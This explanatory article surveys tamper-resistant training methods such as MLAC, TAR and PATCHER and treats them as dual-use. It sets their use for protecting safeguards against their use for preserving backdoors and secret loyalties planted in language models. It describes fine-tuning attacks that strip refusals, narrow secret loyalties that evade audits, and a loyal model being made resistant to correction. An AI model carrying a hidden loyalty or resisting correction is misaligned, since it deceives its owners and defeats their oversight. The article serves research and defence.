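# Tamper-resistant training as a dual-use technique: protecting safeguards and protecting hidden loyalties

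## What do tamper resistance and a planted loyalty mean?

Tamper-resistant training is a set of methods meant to make a chosen behaviour of an AI model survive later attempts to train it away. Researchers developed these methods to protect safeguards, such as refusing to help with weapons, in language models that anyone can download. But someone who secretly built an unwelcome behaviour into a model would also want it to last, and nothing obvious limits these methods to desirable behaviours.

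Suppose a company publishes a language model that it has trained to refuse requests for help with making nerve agents. A stranger downloads the model and gives it a short course of extra training, called fine-tuning, to stop the refusals. Suppose also that a government ministry has bought a different model, which it runs on its own machines, and that someone in the supply chain has trained that model to favour a foreign state when certain subjects come up. The ministry suspects a hidden loyalty but cannot prove it, so it fine-tunes the model too, hoping to remove the loyalty. The stranger and the ministry are both removers, people who train a model to take a behaviour out of it. If the company finds a way to make its model resist the stranger's fine-tuning, a malicious supplier may be able to use the same method against the ministry.

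The ministry is invented, but the worry behind it is current. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) describes more than 2,800 trials that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran on five code-writing models, four of them Chinese. Three of the Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the prompt presented the user as working for the US government; for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, the increase was roughly 130 percent. The remaining Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five. Booz Allen said its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and called the results a snapshot from a single experiment. An owner in the ministry's position might well have to act on similarly limited evidence.

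### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights: numbers, usually billions of them, that a computer combines with the incoming text to work out what should follow. Training sets these numbers. The training software gives the model an example, measures how far the output falls from the wanted one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If θ stands for all the weights together, L(θ) for the error on the examples and η for the size of the step, one step of training is

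θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ), the gradient, records how the error would change with each weight. Developers first run this process over an enormous body of text. That stage, pretraining, gives the model its grammar and most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is more of the same process, starting from the finished weights and usually with a small dataset. The formula has a place for the examples and none for the trainer's purpose. As far as the arithmetic goes, the stranger and the ministry differ only in the examples they feed in.

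Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a great deal of memory for a large model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular method that uses less memory by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small add-on. It replaces a weight matrix W, with d rows and d columns, with W + BA, and trains only B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, d columns). With d = 4,096 and r = 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the add-on holds 65,536, or 256 times fewer. This lets people with modest hardware fine-tune sizeable models, which helps both those trying to remove safeguards and those trying to remove planted loyalties. Someone who can only chat with a model through a website can't do either kind of fine-tuning unless the vendor sells it as a service.

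### Safeguards and how they come off

A model that has only been pretrained will continue instructions for making poison as readily as any other instructions. Developers therefore train it to refuse by fine-tuning it on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or on ratings in which refusals score higher than compliant answers.

Refusals of this sort are easy to lose, because the training changes how the model responds to requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Adversaries who fine-tune a model often only need to remove its refusals, not teach it new harmful skills, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that training on a hundred harmful examples cut refusal rates on six models from above 90 percent to 6 percent or less. They could still tell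 harmful prompts from harmless ones by reading the damaged models' internal activity, although this worked almost as well on models that had never had refusal training.

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. The developer picks a subject, such as the handling of dangerous viruses, and trains the model until it does badly on questions about that subject, while training on other material to preserve its remaining abilities. A model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge, but after successful unlearning it would answer badly even when it tried, and a misuser would have to teach it the subject again. Current methods probably do not achieve this. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* concludes that existing safeguards for downloadable models improve baseline safety but do not eliminate the harmful knowledge learned in pretraining.

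A tampering attack changes a model's weights, or the activations it computes while running, to remove a behaviour the developer built in. Tamper-resistant training, or hardening, is meant to make the behaviour survive such an attack. A prominent example is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2025.

### Backdoors and planted loyalties

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so tests that omit it find nothing wrong. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* describes a software agent from Microsoft Research that passed all its evaluations but ran an attacker's command once the trigger appeared. Microsoft had not seen the technique used outside the laboratory. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024)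 showed that backdoors can also outlast some later training.

A planted loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, installed in a model without the knowledge of its users or owners. Researchers call this a "secret loyalty" and the beneficiary the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without notice to operators, auditors or users.

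The definition excludes two related problems. One is misalignment that emerges by accident in training, which has no principal. The other is a loyalty that the developer writes into a public specification, which is overt, so customers, journalists and regulators can object to it. For instance, the Chinese models in Booz Allen's tests declined some coding tasks that touched on subjects such as Taiwanese independence. Chinese law openly requires models to reflect "Core Socialist Values", so refusals that follow from that law are overt.

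In real cases, it can be harder to tell whether a loyalty was planted. In one case the position paper mentions, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended. If so, nobody planted it, but users could not have known that from the answers.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a study of backdoors and secret loyalties, lists nation states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems among the attackers who might plant a loyalty on purpose. It rates the technical capability of states as very high and their budgets as almost unconstrained. An insider has only an individual's resources, but already has legitimate access to the training infrastructure and data.

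### Narrow and general loyalties

The forum post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes how loyalties vary in activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty shows. Action breadth is the extent to which the model chooses its own actions rather than carrying out one the attacker specified beforehand. A simple backdoor is narrow in both respects.

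Someone who plants a narrow loyalty chooses a kind of response and the kind of situation that should trigger it. The response stays more or less fixed, but the model has to recognise the situation however a user words it. Someone who plants a general loyalty chooses only the goal, and the model works out case by case what would serve its principal and whether acting is worth the risk of exposure.

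Researchers have built the narrow kind. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made what they describe as its first model organisms, meaning models to which researchers deliberately give a bad behaviour in order to study it. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Instruct in three sizes, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. If a user held extreme views, and acting on them would help one specific politician, the model encouraged the user to go ahead. Otherwise it behaved as an ordinary assistant. Their definition of the loyalty is statistical. Write A for the principal and c for the activating condition; then the loyalty is a measurable gap

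P(output favours A | c, trained model) > P(output favours A | c, original model)

that vanishes when c is absent. On fresh test conversations the behaviour appeared about 70 percent of the time at every size. It appeared in at most one conversation in 40 when the activating condition was missing, and in at most one in 100 when a different politician stood to gain. A fixed-trigger backdoor that they trained for comparison worked nearly every time and took hold much faster, a difference they put down to the complexity of what the loyal models had to learn.

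General loyalties are so far mostly theoretical. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes the extreme form, a model that constantly uses its full strategic awareness to pursue a hidden goal, without needing a password to trigger it. Another forum post, *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, reports early experiments in that direction, which extend the range of actions of Lamerton and Roger's models. How broad activation and action can become is still an open question, and MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a description of a research training stream, lists it as something for its projects to explore.

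The model may learn a different loyalty from the one the attacker intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that an attacker who wants loyalty to a single dictator might end up with a model that favours authoritarian governments everywhere, which would expose it. The post finds little evidence that this has hampered anyone yet. However, that evidence comes from narrow loyalties and simple favouritism, and may be a poor guide to a goal that has to hold up across every kind of work a model does.

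General loyalties matter mainly because they could help someone seize political power. Tom Davidson and co-authors argued in 2025 that secret loyalties are a key risk factor for AI-enabled coups. Anyone who has seized a state by force has needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and some of them can refuse. If AI systems secretly loyal to one person take over much of their work, that check weakens, and everyone else may still believe it is in place. Forethought adds that a secretly loyal model that had almost fully automated AI research could tamper with development so that future models share its loyalty. These scenarios assume general loyalties, wide deployment and abilities well beyond those of Lamerton and Roger's models, which only gave dangerous encouragement in chat.

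### The two cases compared

| | Released model with refusals | Purchased model with a planted loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Who installs the behaviour | The developer, openly | A state, an insider or someone else with access to the training, in secret |
| Who wants it gone | A misuser who has downloaded the weights | The new owner |
| What the remover knows | What the behaviour is and how to provoke it | Often neither the principal nor the activating condition, perhaps not even that a loyalty exists |
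| Outcome most people would call good | The behaviour survives | The behaviour disappears |

The cases differ most in what the remover knows. The stranger can ask a forbidden question, see the refusal, and write training examples in which the model answers. This is targeted removal, which uses examples of the behaviour the remover wants to change. Unless the ministry discovers the loyalty, it has no such examples and can only try untargeted removal, which is general training on ordinary material in the hope that the unwanted behaviour fades.

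A planted loyalty is hard to discover by questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger tried five question-and-answer techniques on their loyal models, and none exposed the loyalty when the auditor did not know the principal, even if the auditor knew the activating condition. When the auditor knew the principal was a particular politician, the best technique succeeded in 17 percent of attempts on the most easily exposed of the three models. The tests were small, with 30 attempts for each combination of technique and model, and the auditors did not examine the weights, which a model's owner could do.

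The last row of the table is not always clear-cut. According to Help Net Security, one of the models in the Booz Allen tests, MiniMax M2.5, repeatedly refused to check the code of a US weapons system for security flaws. An American owner would want to remove that refusal, and would see a hardening method that preserved it as much like one that protected a planted loyalty.

An attacker who plants a loyalty in a model needs it to survive later training. Suppose somebody plants one nine months into a year-long training run. The developer's training in the remaining three months might erase it by accident, so *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that the attacker must also make the model incorrigible, meaning resistant to later correction. Planting the loyalty at the very end of the run would not avoid the problem, because companies keep updating their models after release.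 The post leaves open whether defenders could use the same strategy to train a model to resist having a loyalty inserted.

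## How can training make a behaviour resist later fine-tuning?

Hardening trains a model to keep a behaviour after someone changes its weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only improves behaviour at the current weights. The developer simulates an attack by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the model, measures how the copy behaves, and then adjusts the original so that the next attacked copy will behave better. This takes much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, so several later methods replace the simulated attack with something that takes less.

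### Where the idea came from

Hardening grew out of meta-learning, the study of how to train a model so that it responds well to further training. MAML, a method from 2017, searches for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) used similar techniques to search instead for starting weights from which a model would struggle to learn a harmful task.

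Their standard of success was a model that gives an attacker no head start. They measured the head start as

gain = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θᵣ, Dₙ))

where Dₙ is a set of n training examples for the harmful task, f is a fine-tuning procedure, and M is the score of the resulting model. The weights θ belong to the released model, and θᵣ to a network with random weights. Each maximum runs over the procedures that the attacker can afford to try. If the gain is zero or less, the attacker might as well start from scratch. The measure suits attackers who are short of data. Somebody with plenty of data could teach the task even to a random network, and the defender could then only hope to make the training slower, a case that Henderson and colleagues left for later work.

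Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the model trains on the harmful task for K steps, and the software records its loss after each one. In the outer loop, the software updates the original weights:

θ ← θ − η∇(ℓ_d − (1/K) Σ ℓ_h,k)

Here ℓ_d is the loss on a task the developer wants to keep, and ℓ_h,k is the copy's loss on the harmful task after k steps. Because the sum is subtracted, the update raises the harmful loss while lowering ℓ_d. Without ℓ_d, the easiest way to raise the harmful loss would be to ruin the whole network. The outer loop also strengthens the simulated attacker by tuning its learning rate (the step size η in its updates) and the small classifier it starts from.

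Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. They wanted the model to remain able to identify a person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. They first replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a random network learned to identify gender from ten examples. Training without an inner loop had no visible effect on what a fine-tuned model could do. With 16 inner steps, fine-tuned models did little better than random networks, even when the attacker trained for up to 1,000 steps. Rehearsing the attacker's fine-tuning in the inner loop therefore seems to matter, at least for one two-way classification on a tiny model.

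The developer has to choose in advance which task to block and must have training examples of it. Henderson and colleagues leave that choice, and the values behind it, to the model's creator.

### TAR step by step

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) brought this approach to much larger models that generate text. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They tested whether the hardened model's safety score stayed high after a broad range of strong attacks. They assumed that the attacker doesn't have a significant share of the computation used in pretraining, since anyone who did could train a model without safeguards. A model with random weights would pass this test, so they also required the hardened model to keep its general abilities.

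They hardened both unlearning and refusals. The unlearning version, which targets knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, is easier to follow.

The method begins with an initial safeguard that doesn't have to resist tampering. The software assigns a fixed random vector to each token (a word or piece of a word) in hazardous text. Training then pulls the model's internal activations on each token towards its vector, while ordinary training on harmless text continues. Afterwards the model does little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the hazardous subject, but common fine-tuning attacks can restore most of the lost accuracy.

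Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, credited this initial safeguard with much of the eventual resistance. But in the published version, leaving it out hardly changed average accuracy on hazardous biology questions after an attack, which was 35.5 percent without it and 35.2 percent with it, where guessing gives 25. Accuracy before any attack was much higher without it, at 47.3 percent compared with 28.1. The initial safeguard seems mainly to install the behaviour, while the later training makes it last. Between the two versions, the team cleaned contaminated training data, retrained its models and changed the set of attacks, so the preprint's numbers are not directly comparable with the published ones.

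In each round, the software then simulates an attack by drawing one from a prepared set and fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, changing all of its weights. The biology set contained six attacks, combining three kinds of training data with two learning rates. One kind of data began with harmless text and switched to hazardous text partway through. Tamirisa and colleagues added it after such attacks broke an earlier version of the defence.

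The software then tests the attacked weights on hazardous text that the simulated attack did not train on. It computes a tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the safeguard still works, and the gradient of that loss. A separate calculation, on harmless text and with the weights as they were before the attack, gives the gradient of a loss that measures damage to general ability. If g_TR and g_retain are the two gradients, the update is

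θ ← θ − η(λ_TR·g_TR + λ_retain·g_retain)

The software applies this update to the pre-attack weights and discards the attacked ones. The next round attacks the updated model, so the simulated attacker always faces the latest defence. The team ran 750 rounds for the weapons subjects.

Put together, these steps amount to a search for the weights that solve

min over θ of: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

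| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The weights that the developer is training |
| attack(θ) | The weights that result when a simulated attack starts from θ |
| E | The average over simulated attacks drawn from the prepared set |
| L_TR | The tamper-resistance loss |
| D_TR | Hazardous text for measuring L_TR, kept apart from the text that the simulated attacks train on |
| L_retain | The loss that measures damage to general ability |
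| D_retain | Harmless text for measuring L_retain |
| λ_TR, λ_retain | Numbers that set how much each goal counts |

The ability loss has two parts. For a harmless text x it is

L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

L_LM is the ordinary error in predicting the next token. The other part penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activations, h_θ(x), and those of θ₀, the model just after the initial safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues found in the preprint that without this penalty, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 54.9 to 49.6 percent.

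Making a model resistant to tampering conflicts with preserving its general capabilities. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised λ_TR from 1 to 4 and kept λ_retain the same, the model became more resistant, but its accuracy on general knowledge dropped from 62.5 to 54.7 percent. The unprotected model scored 67.3 percent.

### Avoiding differentiation through the attack

To compute g_TR exactly, the software would have to work out how a small change in the original weights alters the loss at the end of the attack. That is awkward, because moving the starting point also changes the gradient at every later step. Take a model with a single weight. One attack step moves it from θ to θ − ηL′(θ), where L is the attacker's loss. By the chain rule, a small change in θ changes the result by a factor of

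1 − ηL″(θ)

where L″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. After 64 steps the overall factor is a product of 64 such terms. With 8 billion weights, each term becomes a matrix with 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns. Software can avoid writing these matrices out in full, but it still has to work back through the whole attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues use an approximation from earlier work on meta-learning. They write the attacked weights as the original weights plus a displacement:

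attack(θ) = θ + attack′(θ)

They then treat the displacement as if it did not depend on θ. In the single-weight case, this sets every factor to 1. The software can then fine-tune the model in the usual way, compute the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights, and apply that gradient to the original weights. This is a first-order method because it ignores second derivatives such as L″. The approximation is good when the attack is short, its steps are small and the loss curves gently. It gets worse as the simulated attack gets longer, which is a drawback because the training benefits from long attacks.

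TAR also measures L_TR at several points during each attack, since each point is the end of a shorter attack. Measuring at every fourth step of a 64-step attack, for instance, gives 16 attacked models from a single run. These models are closely related, so they are less informative than models from 16 independent attacks, but they take far less compute to produce.

### Why entropy worked better than the attacker's loss

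MLAC trains a model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. For a language model, this loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. When Tamirisa and colleagues used this goal for hazardous knowledge, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low in later steps, so the defence delayed the attacker only briefly.

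Maximising cross-entropy can make training unstable, because the loss grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero. However, the attacker still recovered quickly when Tamirisa and colleagues capped the loss in their comparison, so the lack of a limit can't be the only reason for the recovery.

A high cross-entropy also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Henderson and colleagues had already noticed this in binary classifiers. A classifier that gets every answer wrong has a very high loss, but swapping its two labels makes every answer right. So they let the simulated attacker recalibrate the classifier's outputs, so that reversed answers no longer counted as a successful defence.

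TAR maximises entropy instead. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H is highest when all tokens are equally likely. The output then contains no information about which token comes next, and the attacker's cross-entropy equals log V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's, log V is about 11.8. Training software minimises losses, so TAR maximises H by setting L_TR = −H.

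The ceiling helps because TAR averages over many points along the simulated attack. Entropy can't exceed log V at any point, so a very high value at the start can't make up for low values later, and the average reaches its maximum only if entropy is at the ceiling throughout. By the end of hardening, the simulated attacker made no progress at any point in its 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as keeping the attacker's loss flat at a high value, not just raising its starting value.

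When the protected behaviour is a refusal, L_TR is the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), because random output would not serve as a refusal. DPO is a common training method that uses pairs of answers to the same request, and here its loss falls as the model comes to favour the refusal over the harmful answer. The simulated attacker trains the model on harmful answers, and the loss then measures whether the attacked model still favours refusals. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, so a developer could in principle substitute a loss for some other behaviour.

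### Four ways to prepare for an attacker

Other methods of preparing models for fine-tuning attacks look quite different from TAR. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences, including MLAC and TAR, and reduces them to four templates. All four build on an ordinary alignment loss, L_align, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. L_c is the part of L_align that concerns harmless requests. The harmful loss, L_h, is the model's error in producing harmful answers, and a misuser fine-tunes the model to reduce it.

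| Template | Loss that the defender minimises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stability to bounded changes | max over δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λL_c(θ) | Vaccine |
| Removal of harmful information | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | RepNoise |
| Simulated attack | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′) | MLAC, TAR, Booster |
| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM |

In the table, δ is a change of limited size to the model, θ′ is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and α, β and λ set the importance of each term. R, R_purge and L_couple are penalties whose form varies by method.

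Harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activations, which may cause its refusals to break down. Vaccine prepares the model for this shift without doing any harmful fine-tuning. While the model is learning to refuse, Vaccine disturbs the activations in every layer, choosing the disturbances of limited size that do the most damage, so the model has to learn to refuse in spite of them. A real attack may push the activations further than these disturbances did.

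RepNoise targets the knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. It pushes the activations for harmful inputs towards random noise in each layer, which leaves little structure that gradient descent on L_h can use. TAR's initial safeguard for weapons knowledge uses a similar idea.

Booster uses the shortest possible simulated attack, a single step. Let g be the gradient of the harmful loss, and let the step have a fixed length s in the direction that reduces this loss fastest. The harmful loss then falls by approximately

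L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′) ≈ s‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the steepness of the loss at the current weights. Booster penalises this fall. In effect, it moves the model to a place where the harmful loss is nearly flat, so that an attacker makes slow progress at first. One step reveals little about the terrain further away.

AntiDote trains a second network to attack the model. This network takes the model's activations as input and generates a LoRA add-on designed to break the safeguard, while the model is trained to keep preferring safe answers with the add-on in place. Zloczower and colleagues discuss AntiDote as a simulated attack but list it in their tables under stability to bounded changes. Both labels are reasonable, since a trained adversary generates the add-on and a LoRA add-on is a restricted change to the weights.

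SEAM leaves the attacker free to reduce the harmful loss but attaches a cost. Suppose the attacker takes one step along the harmful gradient g_h, and let g_c be the gradient of the loss on harmless tasks. That loss becomes approximately

L_c(θ − ηg_h) ≈ L_c(θ) − η(g_h · g_c)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the product g_h · g_c is negative, and a training step towards harmful answers raises the loss on harmless tasks. SEAM trains the model to have opposing gradients, so fine-tuning it on harmful answers should also make it worse at harmless tasks.

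### Anchoring and self-destruction

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable. Zloczower and colleagues divide the fifteen defences by which of these two qualities they try to deny. Twelve are anchoring defences, which aim to keep the harmful loss high however the attacker trains, so that the model never becomes harmful. The other three are self-destruction defences, which let the harmful loss fall but aim to ruin the model's general ability in the process.

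Methods that share a template can have different aims, and a simulated attack can serve either one. Booster simulates one harmful fine-tuning step and penalises the model for becoming more harmful, which is anchoring. CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, but then trains the attacked model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. If that works, a real attacker who takes similar steps will end up with a useless model.

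MLAC counts as anchoring because it is designed to stop the model from learning the harmful task while leaving its other abilities intact, even though Henderson and colleagues called their models self-destructing.

TAR also counts as anchoring, although in practice it does some of both. Where its safeguard against weapons knowledge survived an attack, Tamirisa and colleagues found that the attacked model also did badly on harmless subjects. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful after an attack is the attacker's problem. But an honest user could also damage a hardened model unintentionally by fine-tuning it on biology papers that happen to include hazardous passages. Fine-tuning on unrelated material seems safer. In a small test, two hardened models improved at economics after training on economics texts and recovered little or no hazardous knowledge.

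When testers attack a self-destructing model, they have to measure its general ability as well as whether it gives harmful answers. Harmful answers alone don't show that the attack succeeded, because it may also have made the model incoherent.

### A toy example of a defence that runs out

According to Zloczower and colleagues, all four templates prepare the model only for a limited attacker, and nothing enforces the protection after release. The toy example below uses invented numbers to show how a defence could look perfect in a simulated attack and then fail.

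In a simple example, a model has one weight and an attacker fine-tunes it with plain gradient descent. Hardening has placed the weight on a nearly flat stretch of the harmful loss, 0.5 long with a slope of 0.01. Beyond that stretch, the slope is 1. Each step moves the weight by the learning rate times the slope.

At a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the flat stretch covers 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A simulated attack of 64 steps covers 0.064, about an eighth of the stretch, and reduces the harmful loss by only 0.00064. The developer sees almost no progress and concludes that the defence works. A real attacker who keeps going reaches the end of the stretch after 500 steps, having reduced the harmful loss by 0.005. The next step, on the steep part, covers 0.1 and reduces the loss by 0.1, twenty times as much as the previous 500 steps combined.

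An attacker can also take bigger steps. At a learning rate of 1, each step covers 0.01, so the attacker leaves the flat stretch after 50 steps, fewer than the developer simulated. If the developer had simulated attacks at that learning rate, they would have found the steep part and could have trained against it.

In practice, attackers commonly use AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so a uniformly gentle slope would hardly slow it down. A flat stretch that does slow AdamW must work in some other way, for example by making the gradients point in inconsistent directions. Zloczower and colleagues describe the flat stretch as only one possible mechanism. TAR's loss for refusals, for instance, need not flatten the harmful loss.

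Still, some evidence indicates that the length of the simulated attack matters, as in the example. Tamirisa and colleagues hardened models with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and then attacked each model for 1,000 steps. With longer simulated attacks, the real attacker's loss stayed high for more steps before it dropped.

### Reusing one long attack: PATCHER

TAR could simulate longer attacks, but it needs a new attack for every update, so 15,000 updates with 300-step attacks would take 4.5 million attack steps. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each simulated attack many times.

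PATCHER alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for a few hundred steps and subtracts the original weights from the attacked ones. The difference, δ, is the attack vector, which records how far and in what direction the attack moved each weight. In the defence stage, the software adds the same δ to the model at every update and trains the original weights to reduce

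α·L(θ + δ) + (1 − α)·L(θ)

where L is the model's error on safe answers to harmful requests. The α part trains the model to behave safely after the attack, and the rest trains it to behave safely before one. PATCHER's developers gave the two parts equal importance, because the model could become incoherent when they trained only on the attacked weights. After many defence updates, the software runs a new attack on the improved model and the cycle starts again.

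In the standard version, each attack lasts 300 steps and is reused for 1,000 defence updates, and this cycle runs 15 times. The 15,000 updates therefore require 4,500 attack steps, a thousandth of the number needed if each update used a new 300-step attack.

TAR treats the attack vector as constant while it computes one update. PATCHER takes this approximation further by reusing the same vector for hundreds of updates. The reused vector becomes less accurate as the model changes, because a fresh attack would produce a slightly different one. PATCHER's developers argue that this happens slowly. After k updates with learning rate η, the model has moved by an amount proportional to ηk. Moving the starting point of a T-step attack by a small distance changes the attack vector by that distance times an amount proportional to ηT. The resulting error is therefore proportional to η²Tk, and because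 η is very small, η² is much smaller.

Their analysis also shows what a longer simulated attack can and can't correct. Let T_sim and T_real be the lengths of the simulated and the real attack. With a fresh attack vector and T_sim no greater than T_real, the relative error in the defender's gradient is at most about

η[M₋·T_real + M₊·G·(T_real − T_sim)]

M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the attacker's and the defender's losses curve, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradients relative to the defender's. The term with T_real − T_sim shrinks to zero as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. The term with M₋ comes from treating the displacement as constant and remains however long the simulation runs. Both terms are upper bounds for sufficiently small learning rates. They assume that the simulated and real attackers train on the same data, so they explain the design but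 guarantee little in practice.

In the developers' experiments, reusing a vector for 500 updates instead of 200 made little difference to the model's resistance, while reusing it for 1,000 weakened resistance somewhat. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps increased resistance a great deal, and lengthening it further brought smaller gains. The developers suspect that the real and simulated attacks eventually diverge because a real attacker uses different data.

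The savings on a complete training run are smaller than the thousandfold figure suggests. The reported training times were 1 hour for ordinary refusal training, 2.25 hours for PATCHER and 2.5 for TAR. PATCHER used 44 gigabytes of memory and TAR used 71. Booster, which uses a one-step attack, took 3.3 hours, and Vaccine took 1.3. A parallel version of PATCHER runs the attack and defence stages on separate processors and lets the defence use a slightly outdated attack. It took 1.55 hours but used 91 gigabytes.

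Longer simulations raise the limit of the defence but don't remove it. In the toy example, 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 would cover 0.3 of the 0.5, which is not far enough to reach the steep part. A simulation of more than 500 steps would reach it, and the developer could then try to extend the flat stretch. But the developer has to choose the simulation's length before releasing the model, without knowing how long an attacker will train.

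## How well have these defences held up under attack?

Hardened safeguards have usually done much worse in independent tests than in tests by their developers. Developers tend to test against a fixed list of attacks. Small changes to those attacks, or just more training, often bring the harmful behaviour back. PATCHER has the best recent results against attackers who change all of a model's weights, but those results come from its developers.

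### TAR's claims and scores

In the 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR's safeguards survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning. They had tested 28 attacks, the longest of which ran for 5,000 steps. In the version published at the ICLR 2025 conference, they claimed resistance to hundreds of steps, after 26 attacks that ran for 500 steps by default. They also toned down the abstract, replacing a statement that tamper resistance is a tractable problem with one that progress on it is possible.

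The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used to measure hazardous knowledge. Guessing would score 25%. The questions cover the expert knowledge that weapons work depends on, rather than weapons themselves, so a model that can't answer them should also lack the more dangerous knowledge. The scores after attack are averages over all the attacks.

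| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack (preprint) | TAR after attack (preprint) | TAR before attack (published) | TAR after attack (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 29.2 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

These scores were far better than those of earlier unlearning methods. A model treated with one such method, RMU, scored 31.2 percent on biology before any attack, an average of 57.7 percent after the preprint's attacks, and an average of 64.9 percent after the published version's attacks. So the later attacks, though shorter, seem to have been stronger on average, which may explain part of TAR's decline on biology.

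An attacker can try several attacks and keep the best result, so a defence's worst result matters more than its average. Of the 26 attacks on biology in the published version, 18 left the model's accuracy at 30 percent or below, but six raised it above 50 percent. The most successful reached 68 percent, almost as high as the undefended model's accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR's resistance varied against parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA and against some learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks. They expected later work to fix this easily, because they had patched particular weaknesses themselves.

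TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get round refusals succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on average against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 percent against the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also reduced the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Repeating the same attack

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful inputs towards noise. The team included Peter Henderson, who had introduced MLAC. They attacked the models released by each defence's developers, mostly with attacks that the developers claimed their defences could resist.

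RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order, so every repeat of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most damaging of the five runs made the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

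They also repeated three of the attacks on TAR's biology safeguard, running each five times with different random seeds. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45 percent. In the new runs, each attack reached more than 60 percent at least once. The original figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were genuine, but a single run had given a poor idea of what each attack could do.

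This is a matter of simple probability. If an attack works with probability p on each run, the chance that at least one of n runs works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attack works three times in ten (an invented figure). A developer who runs it once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who runs it five times has an 83 percent chance of at least one success. The attacker can tell which run worked by asking the model a forbidden question. Someone looking for a hidden loyalty would not have that check.

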